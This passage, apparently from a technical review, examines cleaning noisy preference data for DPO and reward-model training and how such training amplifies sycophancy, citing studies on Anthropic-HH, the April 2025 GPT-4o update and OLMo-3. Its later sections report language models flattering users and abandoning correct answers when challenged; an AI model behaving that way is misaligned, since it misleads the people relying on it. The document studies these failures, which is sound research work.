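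The grader may also share biases with the six reward models that voted. When Yeh and Li rescored the answers with two other reward models, removing comparisons by majority vote still came first in most cases. The result therefore isn't due to a quirk of one grader, but it could still reflect a bias common to reward models. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure recall or false alarms without true labels.

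### Why removal usually beats flipping

Five of the flagging rules in PrefCleanBench have both a removal and a flipping version. Across the four datasets, removal gave a higher reward than flipping in 16 of 20 cases. Removal beat no cleaning in 13 cases, and flipping did so in three.

Removing flagged comparisons can leave a lower error rate than flipping them, because flipping makes correct labels wrong when the detector is mistaken. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 1,000 comparisons with a precision of 60%. Removing them leaves 1,400 wrong labels among 9,000, or 15.6%. Flipping them corrects 600 labels but makes 400 others wrong, which leaves 1,800 wrong labels among 10,000, or 18%. Flipping does worse here because 40% of the flipped labels are wrong, compared with 15.6% of the rest. It gives the lower error rate only if the flipped comparisons contain a smaller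 share of errors than the rest of the data, which in this example requires a precision above 87.5%.

A unanimous vote should have higher precision than a majority vote. On Anthropic-HH, which is probably noisy, flipping by unanimous vote did achieve a higher reward than removal (6.84 against 6.28).

Flipping also can't repair a comparison whose prompt or responses are bad. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 comparisons that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged prompts were only a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses tended to be generic or made up, so neither response was worth preferring. Training began by imitating the chosen responses, so flipping such a comparison only gave the model a different poor response to imitate.

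### Removing comparisons by influence

Tests of pruning by influence have been smaller. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias took 8,500 comparisons from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, and estimated each one's influence on 100 validation comparisons. They then removed the most harmful ones and retrained a reward model with about one billion parameters. The largest gain in accuracy was 1.5%, from removing 10% of the data. This gain isn't statistically significant, because they tried several removal rates and, with 1,000 test comparisons, the standard error of an accuracy between 55% and 75% is about 1.5 percentage points.

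Gradient similarity was better than influence at finding helpful comparisons, but removing the comparisons it rated most harmful worked no better than random removal. The two methods agreed strongly on which comparisons were worst. If they removed mostly the same ones, retraining should have given similar results, so influence's better result from removal may be due to chance.

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report results that contradict both rankings' assumption that the comparisons rated most helpful are the ones to keep. They trained two small models with DPO on 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and scored each comparison by its gradient similarity to 3,000 validation comparisons, with a higher score meaning more helpful. They then split the training data into thirds by score and continued training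 on each third separately.

Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test comparisons. With the middle third, the loss fell steadily. With the highest third, it fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing, because the model had greatly increased a few margins while reducing many others. For example, raising one margin from 3 to 8 lowers the loss by only 0.05, while lowering another from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.38.

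Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a truncated influence function, which keeps only comparisons with medium scores. They argue that the validation labels are also imperfect, so a comparison that matches them extremely well may be matching their flaws.

Computing exact scores for the 5,000 comparisons took about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, even for a model with one billion parameters. Computing two approximate scores took five minutes in total. The first is the comparison's loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. A large difference means that learning the validation set also helped with this comparison. The second is the implicit reward margin, which a data map of DPO training would also use. The faster method keeps a comparison only if both scores are in the middle range. Its selections overlapped with the exact method's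 by 70% to 78%, only somewhat more than the 64% expected from two random selections that each kept 64% of the data.

The low-compute method still worked well in training. Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO on the 64% of UltraFeedback that the method kept, beat its pre-DPO version on 84.0% of UltraFeedback prompts. Training on the full dataset gave 77.6%, a random 64% gave 74.8%, and filtering with an external reward model gave 82.7%. The random selection did worse than the full dataset, so the gain didn't come merely from training on less data. The paper reports an average relative gain of 11.4% for this model across four benchmarks, which is 8.8 percentage points.

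Zhang and colleagues also trained models on only the comparisons that their method had dropped. These models still beat their starting point in 11 of 12 tests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, did so on 64% of UltraFeedback prompts. If most of the dropped labels had been wrong, the models should have become worse, so the dropped comparisons were apparently less useful rather than mostly mislabelled. The method also selected different comparisons for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families.

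### How much noise training can tolerate

Cleaning has little to offer if wrong labels do little harm. Suppose a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, and people really prefer the first response with probability p. The data then show a preference of

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p at 80% and ε at 30%, this is 62%. The correct margin of 1.39 shrinks to 0.49 but stays positive. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, a model with enough data should still rank the responses correctly, though with less confidence.

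*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy, because the models had been overconfident.

The figures at 30% look worse when compared with guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Depending on the dataset and the model, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. The lowest figure is for Llama2-7B on Anthropic-HH. If its peak accuracy was 70%, it fell to about 55%, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

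*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) offers a theory of when noise matters. It assumes that the model represents prompts as two clusters with opposite correct preferences. If the clusters are tight and far apart and data is plentiful, the model gets almost no new comparisons wrong until the noise rate ε comes close to 50%. If the clusters are less distinct, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². By that formula, 30% noise requires about six times as much data as no noise, and 40% requires 25 times as much.

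In Im and Li's tests on Llama models, accuracy held up longer for a behaviour whose positive and negative examples lay further apart in the model's representations. They suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-resistant method if the separation is small. But their theory covers choices between two one-token answers, and its guarantee assumes flips are random. Im and Li expect a higher error rate if somebody chooses which labels to corrupt.

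Accuracy can also miss a decline in the model, because it depends only on the sign of each margin. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared the answers of models trained on noisy labels with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. With 5% of the labels flipped, models trained with rDPO and Dr.DPO, two losses designed to resist noise, won 49% and 51% of the time. With 30% flipped, they won only 27% and 34% of the time. The test used only 80 prompts, but drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

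Errors that follow a pattern can do harm at much lower rates. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) flipped labels according to the lengths of the two responses. On HH Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses differ sharply, flipping 10% of the labels cut the win rate of a small model trained with DPO from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% reduced the model's accuracy from 68% to 52% but its win rate only from 67% to 64%. An auditor therefore can't predict the damage well from the overall noise rate without also knowing which labels are wrong.

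### Keeping every comparison

Instead of deleting or flipping suspicious comparisons, a developer can keep them all and change the loss. The flipping-aware DPO that Xu and colleagues propose builds the formula for noisy preferences into the training loss:

loss = −log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, and ε is the estimated chance that this label was flipped. Two older losses, cDPO and rDPO, use the same ε for every comparison. cDPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. rDPO reweights the loss so that the effects of random flips cancel out on average. The table shows the push each loss gives a comparison when ε is 0.2.

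| Loss | Push at a margin of −2 | Push at a margin of +2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.45 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Flipping-aware DPO largely removes the strong push that comparisons with negative margins exert under ordinary DPO. A comparison has no effect when ε is 0.5, and it pushes the model increasingly in the opposite direction as ε rises above 0.5.

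Flipping-aware DPO estimates ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable they are under the model, and their implicit rewards. These features are the same whichever response is marked as chosen, so they can show that a comparison is error-prone, but not that its label is wrong. Training alternates between improving the estimates of ε and improving the language model.

With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, flipping-aware DPO was 70.8% accurate and ordinary DPO was 51.9% accurate. The test favoured flipping-aware DPO because Xu and colleagues made the flips depend on length and gave the method length features to detect them. Without added flips, the win rate was 66.9% for flipping-aware DPO and 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

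PLC-DPO, proposed by Cho and colleagues, treats each comparison during training as a weighted mixture of correctly labelled, flipped and tied. It sets the weights by comparing the example's margin with recent margins. When 20% of labels were flipped, the "flipped" weight detected them with an AUC of 0.731. Cho and colleagues warn against reading these weights as an audit of the dataset.

Reversing labels helped in PLC-DPO, unlike in PrefCleanBench. Without the "flipped" option, PLC-DPO's average win rate against ordinary DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. PLC-DPO reverses a label only partly and reconsiders it as training continues, so a mistaken flip probably does less harm than a permanent one would. However, Cho and colleagues chose the four benchmarks in this average because those benchmarks showed the clearest trend. The same model won less than half the time on two of the other three.

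A loss of this kind needs accurate estimates of ε. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that one generally can't estimate how likely each label is to be wrong from noisy labels alone. Their method also uses a small set of clean labels, 5% of the training data in their experiments. They tested it on labels for single responses, with a noise rate that varied by response. On HelpSteer, a model trained the ordinary way predicted clean labels worse than always guessing the average would, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of −0.19. Correcting for one overall noise rate raised R² to 0.10, and using a separate rate for each response raised it to 0.34. Pan and colleagues have not yet extended the method to comparisons.

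Cleaning can still help when a model is trained with a noise-aware loss. In PrefCleanBench, training with rDPO on uncleaned data gave a lower reward than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, with 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH. Removing comparisons by majority vote before training raised rDPO's reward on every dataset, to 5.39 on Anthropic-HH, but never to the level of ordinary DPO on uncleaned data.

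## Can these methods find comparisons that reward sycophancy?

Margins and votes are best at finding labels that most judges would reject. Labels that reward sycophancy are often not like this, because the annotator read both responses and genuinely preferred the one that agreed with the user. Many of these labels are harmless or even correct on their own, and few show the usual signs of error, but together they can teach a model to agree too readily.

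### How strongly labels reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human label for 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

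With everything else equal, no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful responses, so the labels reward both agreement with the user and truthfulness.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In 18,060 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points, and the rest were ties. The table gives the corresponding gap for Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from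 users of a public website, and Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic-HH, annotators favoured agreement mostly where it was appropriate, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. Chatbot Arena looks worse, since its voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter.

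Annotators may also reward agreement because they can't tell that the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of responses to a misconception, one that convincingly agreed with it and one that corrected it. The workers, who had no internet access, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

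Preference labels probably aren't the main source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. In all three models' preference data, the chosen responses were still slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on internal activations. Larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning text, so preference labels may have had an indirect effect that this study could not detect. Even so, auditing the comparisons can address only part of the problem.

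### How training enlarges a small tilt

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct it. As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when exp(reward/β) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. If training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average rewards is enough.

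Suppose 55% of people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the agreeing response higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(2.0), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with the false belief 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time. If only 45% of people preferred agreement, the rate would fall to about 5%.

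Whether weak training makes the model more sycophantic depends on the average of these log-odds, not on the number of comparisons in which most people prefer the agreeing response. Suppose 55% of people prefer the agreeing response in nine comparisons, but only 5% do in a tenth. The average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 = −0.11, so weak training would make the model less sycophantic. A few comparisons in which people strongly reject the agreeing response can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it, so an auditor who deleted those few by mistake could make the model more sycophantic.

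Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then drew several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had earned the higher average reward and fell on the others.

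This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but some kinds increased during reinforcement learning.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the tilt is larger when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief. If this still untested conjecture is right, Anthropic-HH would be affected, because its crowdworkers labelled replies to their own messages.

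### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such feedback can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

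Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the ratings. Each thumbs rating also applies to a single response, so it isn't a comparison, but it poses the same problem for an auditor. A user who gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up probably liked it, so the rating was accurate. The harm came from how much weight OpenAI's training gave to many such ratings together, and checking them one by one for errors would probably have found very few.

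### Why sycophantic comparisons can look easy

If annotators consistently reward agreement, a comparison that is labeled in favor of the sycophantic response matches the labels on similar examples. The model can learn this pattern early, and the comparison then falls among those that Swayamdipta and colleagues call easy-to-learn.

Researchers first saw this with images. *Learning from Failure* (2020) describes classifiers trained on data in which an easy but misleading cue usually predicted the label. The loss on images that fitted the cue quickly fell to zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and started to fall only when the other loss was near zero. Early in training, the exceptions would therefore have looked mislabelled, although their labels were correct.

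*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives when this happens in a simplified network that learns from one real cue and one misleading cue. The misleading cue dominates early training if

s × (2α − 1) > c

where α is the share of examples whose label the misleading cue predicts, and s and c measure how strongly the network responds to the misleading cue and the real one. If the misleading cue fits 90% of the labels, it needs to be only 1.25 times as strong as the real one. Agreement is a much less consistent cue. In Anthropic-HH, leaving out ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time. By this formula, agreement would have to be nearly six times as strong a cue as quality before it dominated. Sycophantic comparisons might thus look easy in a dataset with a strong bias and quite ordinary in one with a weak bias.

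A slight bias in the labels can be enough to affect the margins if the cue is as simple as length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), researchers trained reward models for several epochs on three preference datasets and averaged each comparison's margin over the epochs, much as for a data map. Always picking the longer response would have matched only 56% to 63% of the labels. Yet comparisons with higher average margins were more likely to have the longer response as the chosen one. Among comparisons with strongly negative margins, the chosen response was overwhelmingly the shorter one.

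An auditor who deleted the examples at the bottom of such a map would mainly delete labels that go against the length bias, leaving the data more biased. If agreement with the user behaves the same way as length, the deleted comparisons would include many in which an annotator preferred a response that corrected the user. Nobody seems to have made this map for sycophancy.

Deleting the easy comparisons can also reduce accuracy. The same researchers trained on roughly the half of the data with low margins. On a dataset of technical questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy also fell, from 70% to 59.5%. The easy comparisons evidently included many that taught the model something useful.

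### Flipping labels towards length and flattery

Influence estimates don't depend on a comparison looking difficult, so they might find biased labels that a data map misses. Min and colleagues tested this on two training sets of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic-HH, after flipping some labels in each.

To imitate a length bias, they took 20% of the comparisons and marked the longer response as chosen wherever it wasn't already. This flipped 6.56% of all labels. To imitate a sycophancy bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate every response for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and averaged the two ratings. They flipped the label wherever the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 625 comparisons.

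They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each set for four epochs and ranked the comparisons by their influence on the matching target set. The target sets had 2,629 comparisons for length and 171 for sycophancy. They also tried four simpler scores. Confidence is the probability the trained model assigns to the label, and entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. The other two measure how far the model's internal activations on a comparison are from its activations on the target set. The table gives the AUCs.

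| Score | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Confidence | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Influence clearly beat the other scores, but so few labels were flipped that its AUC of 0.711 still implies that most flagged comparisons are sound. The distance scores did worse even though Min and colleagues gave them an advantage by reporting whichever layer of the model had the best AUC.

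Confidence is the closest of these scores to a data map, though Min and colleagues measured it once instead of averaging it over training. In Maini and colleagues' tests on images with random wrong labels, cumulative confidence reached AUCs between 0.86 and 0.97. In Min and colleagues' test, confidence barely beat guessing, as one would expect if biased labels partly support one another. But the AUC was still above 0.5, so the flipped comparisons looked slightly harder than the rest. At a rate of about 4%, the added bias may have been too rare to become an easy pattern. Anthropic-HH also has so many near ties and doubtful labels that even random flips would probably stand out less than they do in images.

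Min and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. They gave each judge three worked examples and asked which of the two responses was more helpful and honest. At the same rate of false alarms, influence detected 14.8 percentage points more of the sycophancy flips than GPT-4o, and 11.9 more than Gemini. For length, it detected 5.3 points more than GPT-4o and 25.6 more than Gemini. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help.

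Both judges date from 2024, and current models are much stronger, so influence might not beat a judge today. The experiment also doesn't show that influence beats a language model asked about sycophancy. The judges had to pick the more helpful response, whereas the same two models had selected the flips by rating sycophancy directly. Reusing those ratings to flag every comparison whose chosen response was the more sycophantic one would catch all the flips.

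### How much depends on the target set

The AUC stopped improving at about 50 target comparisons for length and about 100 for sycophancy, few enough for a small team to check by hand.

In the length experiment, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.620 when the target set came from HelpSteer2. That dataset differs a lot from Anthropic-HH. Its prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from single keywords to long instructions, while Anthropic-HH's are mostly plain questions. Newer models also wrote HelpSteer2's responses. Min and colleagues did not repeat this test for sycophancy, where the AUC was already closer to chance.

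With a target set of long chosen responses, the AUC was 0.202, about as far below 0.5 as 0.800 is above it. Influence seems to have sorted the comparisons by whether they rewarded length, largely regardless of quality. The reward model's accuracy supports this reading. Trained on the original labels, the model was right on 58.5% of validation comparisons with a shorter chosen response and 41.8% of the others. Its overall accuracy was about 49%, no better than guessing.

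Flagging every comparison with a longer chosen response would catch all the length flips and give an AUC of roughly 0.65 to 0.7, without training any model. Sycophancy can't be measured so simply, so the AUC of 0.711 for sycophancy is more useful to an auditor than the higher 0.800 for length.

Min and colleagues then flipped the labels ranked most harmful by influence and retrained the reward model. In the sycophancy experiment, flipping 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy on the target set from 55.6% to 71.9%. Training on the original labels, with none flipped, gave 62.6%. Min and colleagues suggest that the method also corrected biased labels that were already in Anthropic-HH. They may be right, but they measured the gain on the same 171 comparisons they had used to choose which labels to flip. On 150 other comparisons, where the chosen response was the more sycophantic one, accuracy fell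 from 74% to 68%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the reward model learning to favour the less sycophantic response even when it is worse.

### From flipped labels to real annotators

The ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini determined both which labels to flip and which comparisons went into the target set. If the two models mistook ordinary warmth for sycophancy, both sets would contain the same mistake, and influence would score well for finding warm replies. Min and colleagues compared the models' ratings with those of two researchers on 100 responses. The correlation was 0.56, close to the 0.62 between the two researchers, but neither figure is high.

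The flips also depend on small differences in ratings. Each average combines two whole-number ratings, so a gap of less than 1.5 points can only be 0.5 or 1. A gap of 0.5 can arise when one of the two models rates one response a single point higher. Some of the flipped labels probably reward a response that a careful reader wouldn't call more sycophantic.

Real bias may also be harder to detect because an annotator who likes flattery still picks the response that seems better overall. That response may well be better, as when the user is right and the response says so. Each flip, by contrast, reversed a crowdworker's choice, so the newly chosen response was often worse in other ways. Influence may have found some of the flips because they were bad labels in general, which wouldn't help it find sincere choices that reward flattery.

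The original labels bias the result in the opposite direction. In the validation data, the chosen response was the less sycophantic one in 171 of 1,071 comparisons and the more sycophantic one in 150. If the training set was similar, about 2,100 of its unflipped labels also rewarded the more sycophantic response, over three times the number of flips. Any of these labels that ranked highly by influence counted as false alarms, so 0.711 may understate how well influence finds sycophantic labels in general. A small survey of the unaltered data also suggests this, since people rejected more of the labels flagged by influence than of labels picked at random.

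Nobody has yet run the more direct test, in which annotators known to prefer flattery label real responses and an auditor tries to find their labels. The result would probably depend on the dataset, given how much the preference for agreement varies between Anthropic-HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment.

Whoever builds the target set also has to decide when agreement is appropriate, because a sycophancy rating for each response doesn't determine that. The target set favoured the less agreeable response whether or not the user had a valid point. As a result, the chocolate cake comparison, whose chosen response insists on the vanilla, ranked among the four most helpful by influence, even though its label is doubtful.

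## What if the fault is spread across the whole dataset?

Ranking comparisons by difficulty or influence is useful only if some of them do much more harm than the rest. Min and colleagues created such comparisons by flipping labels. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and Columbia described a model that became more sycophantic during preference training, but they could not find the comparisons responsible.

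### A rise with no visible cause

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, a language model with public training data and a public checkpoint from each training stage. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and challenged each answer with 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophantic agreement rate, the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer, was 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

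The DPO dataset contains about 260,000 comparisons, only 4% of which are multi-turn conversations. A keyword search, followed by a check with a language model, found 11 comparisons in which the user corrects a fact. In those, both responses made the requested change, and the chosen one was simply better written.

Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 score how strongly each response endorsed the user's stance. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected responses endorsed it. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. By this measure the labels discourage sycophancy, so this case doesn't fit Shapira and colleagues' explanation that labels reward agreement and training enlarges the effect.

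The rise after DPO was also limited to challenges in which the user objected without offering an alternative. In six further challenges, the user named a particular wrong answer, and the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after.

### The models that wrote the responses

About 125,000 of the comparisons come from delta learning. In these, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote the text. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are the multi-turn conversations.

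On the same test, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%. To find out whether this gap caused the rise, Blank and colleagues kept the delta-learning prompts, generated new responses with other pairs of models, and trained 15 more students. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation (R²) in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with each source model's rate in brackets. Every student started at 12.5%.

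| Wrote the chosen responses | Wrote the rejected responses | Log-ratio | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | −0.6 | 5.1% |
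| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The last row uses the same comparisons as the first with every label reversed, and the student's rate fell to 0.6%. (For the original labels, the paper's main text gives 35% instead of 38.1%.) Reversing the labels is not a remedy, though, because the student's accuracy on the full set of questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% under the original labels. The student had picked up a habit of long-winded answers from Qwen3-0.6B, and some of that loss came from the test cutting them off.

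One row fits the correlation badly, because training towards Qwen3-14B's responses doubled the student's sycophancy rate even though Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B. In most of the pairs that raised the rate, the larger model wrote the chosen responses, so part of the correlation may reflect size or ability. The OLMo 2 pair suggests that size isn't the only factor, because there the larger model is less sycophantic and the student's rate hardly changed.

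A second model, Tülu-3-8B, gives cleaner evidence that the source of the responses matters. Its rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO on the original data, which came entirely from a GPT-judged pool. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### Learning the difference between two sources

Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Somebody shows you two responses, y₁ and y₂, one from each model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that C wrote y₁ is

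p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / (p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁)) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with r(y) = log(p_C(y)/p_R(y))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, so the reward that best explains the labels is high for anything C is more likely to write than R, whether or not it makes a response better. A 32-billion-parameter model differs from a 0.6-billion-parameter one mostly in quality, but also in how readily it backs down.

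This reward scores switching to a wrong answer higher than standing firm by log(13.6/0.6) − log(86.4/99.4), or about 3.3. It does so even though Qwen3-32B stands firm 86% of the time, because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This may be why the student's sycophancy rate, 38.1%, is nearly three times that of the more sycophantic of its two sources.

If the difference between chosen and rejected responses is what transfers, imitating the chosen responses alone should have less effect. Supervised fine-tuning on them raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase a little under half as large as DPO's. Six other losses that contrast good responses with bad ones all raised it at least as much as DPO. The contrast therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the chosen responses alone produced some of the increase.

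The formula doesn't explain how the student learned to back down when challenged, given that its training data contained almost no challenges. That tendency must have generalised from ordinary prompts.

### Searching for the responsible comparisons

Blank and colleagues tried two ways to find a subset of comparisons responsible for the sycophancy. They first used an activation probe, which scores each comparison by how well it matches the change DPO made inside the model. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring comparisons did not reduce sycophancy.

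They then used logit-linear selection, a method for finding comparisons that have a slight statistical association with a chosen trait. They trained a student only on the 25,000 delta-learning comparisons most associated with yielding to pressure. Its rate of yielding was less than 3 points above that of a student trained on a random 25,000, and the two rates did not differ under OLMo's own training settings. Removing the selected comparisons from the data didn't help either. The same method did yield an effective subset of Tulu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, so it can work when such a subset exists.

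They also trained on random samples of the delta-learning comparisons:

| Comparisons | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement rate | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

The student trained on 75,000 comparisons was about as sycophantic as the model trained on all 260,000. Blank and colleagues conclude that over 70% of the dataset could be removed without affecting sycophancy.

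That result shows that the data are redundant, but it's weaker evidence that the fault is spread out. If 1% of the comparisons did all the harm, a random 75,000 would still include about 750 of them, and the rate might grow with sample size in much the same way. All 75,000 came from the delta-learning half. Randomly cutting 70% of the whole dataset would leave only about 37,500 comparisons from that half, and might well reduce the rate. The main evidence for a diffuse fault is that the two targeted searches failed and that changing the source models had a large effect.

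Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, repeated part of this work in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. Their language-model judge marked less than 1% of the same DPO data as sycophantic, with more among the rejected responses than the chosen ones. Removing 30,000 comparisons with their own probe lowered sycophancy only slightly. The passages that activated this probe most strongly looked no different from those that activated random directions.

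Leaving the data unchanged and adding a penalty to the DPO loss worked better. The penalty grows when the margin depends on the model's internal direction for sycophancy. The model can still represent sycophancy, but using it to tell chosen from rejected responses does little to lower the loss. The best version of the penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved DPO's gains on six benchmarks. It worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by losing some of what DPO teaches.

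This supports the diagnosis, because the penalty prevented the rise without removing any comparisons. But it applies the same kind of test to the same data, so it doesn't count as a second case. The method also requires a developer to know which trait to penalise, and for OLMo 3 that became clear only after somebody had measured the finished model.

### Preference training or earlier stages?

Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference training, which seems to contradict this account, especially since two of their three models were OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

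Yang and colleagues also challenged correct answers, in their case to mathematical and medical questions. DPO raised the share of answers that OLMo 3 abandoned from 60.5% to 63.8% and lowered Tülu 3's share from 50.9% to 45.1%. Blank's team found changes in the same directions for both models.

The two studies disagree about the size of the change, and the form of the challenge probably explains most of the gap. Yang's team had GPT-5.5 write rebuttals that escalated from plain disagreement to arguments and citations, and OLMo 3 already gave in to most of these before DPO. Blank's team found that when the user named a wrong answer, the model gave in close to 100% of the time both before and after DPO. DPO apparently taught OLMo 3, which already backed down under strong pressure, to back down under weak pressure too. An auditor who used only forceful challenges would have missed most of the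 change.

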